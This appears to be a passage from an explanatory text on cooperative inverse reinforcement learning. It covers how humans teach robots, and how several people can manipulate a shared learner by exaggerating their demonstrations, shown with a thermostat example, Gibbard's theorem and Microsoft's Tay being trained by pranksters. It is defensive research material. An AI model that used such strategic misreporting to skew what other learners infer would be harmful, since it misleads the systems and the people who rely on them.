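A human acting alone would make two staples, but a human with a robot watching should make one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. An outside observer who assumed the human was acting alone would infer a θ of exactly 0.5 in all these cases, while a robot that knows it is being taught would conclude only that θ lies in that range.

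Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned which places on a map were good from a path the human steered. An expert went straight to the best place and stopped, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher visited other good places too. Over 500 random sets of rewards, with either three or ten features, the robot did better with the teacher on every measure. The teacher was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned, and real people may be less skilled at teaching.

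Finding the best pair of strategies is hard in general, but here the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ, so the best strategies can depend on just the current state and the robot's belief about θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the human's full information to cut the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also drops the assumption that the human is fully rational. It let them solve larger problems, in which the human still taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward for the human by interpreting the human's actions as teaching.

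### When people compete to be learned from

A person benefits from teaching a robot that serves only them, but when a robot serves several people, each of them may gain by misleading it. A later version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that a common maximum-entropy method, which chooses a reward whose expected features match the average of everyone's demonstrations, is easy to manipulate.

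For example, suppose a thermostat with a dial from 10 to 30 degrees learns by averaging the settings that two people choose, and that one wants 20 degrees and the other 24. If both are honest, it settles on 22. The second person can get 24 by choosing 28, but the first will then choose something lower. They keep exaggerating until the first chooses 10 and the second 30, and the thermostat settles on 20. The first person gets the temperature they wanted only because the second can't choose a setting above 30. An observer who took the settings at face value would wrongly conclude that one person wants 10 degrees and the other 30.

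A better averaging rule can't remove the problem in general. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that if nobody can ever gain by behaving strategically, the rule must be a random mixture of rules that either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide, and both kinds are unattractive. Fickinger and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as a real case of manipulation. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks.

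Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Suppose three people vote on three options, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two vote for the second and third options, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to that person on average. Switching to the second option makes it win, which is worth 0.4. But if voters must first live with the option they vote for, for as long as the final result will last, switching loses 0.1 straight away and gains only 0.07 later. This reduces the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from 1/3 to 1/9. (The earlier version of the paper gives 1/9 as the size of the reduction, but it should be 2/9.) If the demonstrations matter enough compared with what the robot does later, acting honestly is always best.

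This gives a rough guide to when an outside observer can trust an inverse game. Recordings of ordinary traffic are fairly safe from pretence, because a driver who pretends to hate tight gaps has to put effort into widening them. A driver who faces a robot that adapts during the interaction has more to gain from pretending, as when driver 2 opened the gap less to exploit the robot's low guess. The analyst can then add the robot to the game as another player, but must also estimate what the driver believes about how the robot learns. The incentive to pretend would be stronger still if thousands of robot cars learned from the same recordings, because a few minutes of exaggerated driving might lead them all to give way for years.
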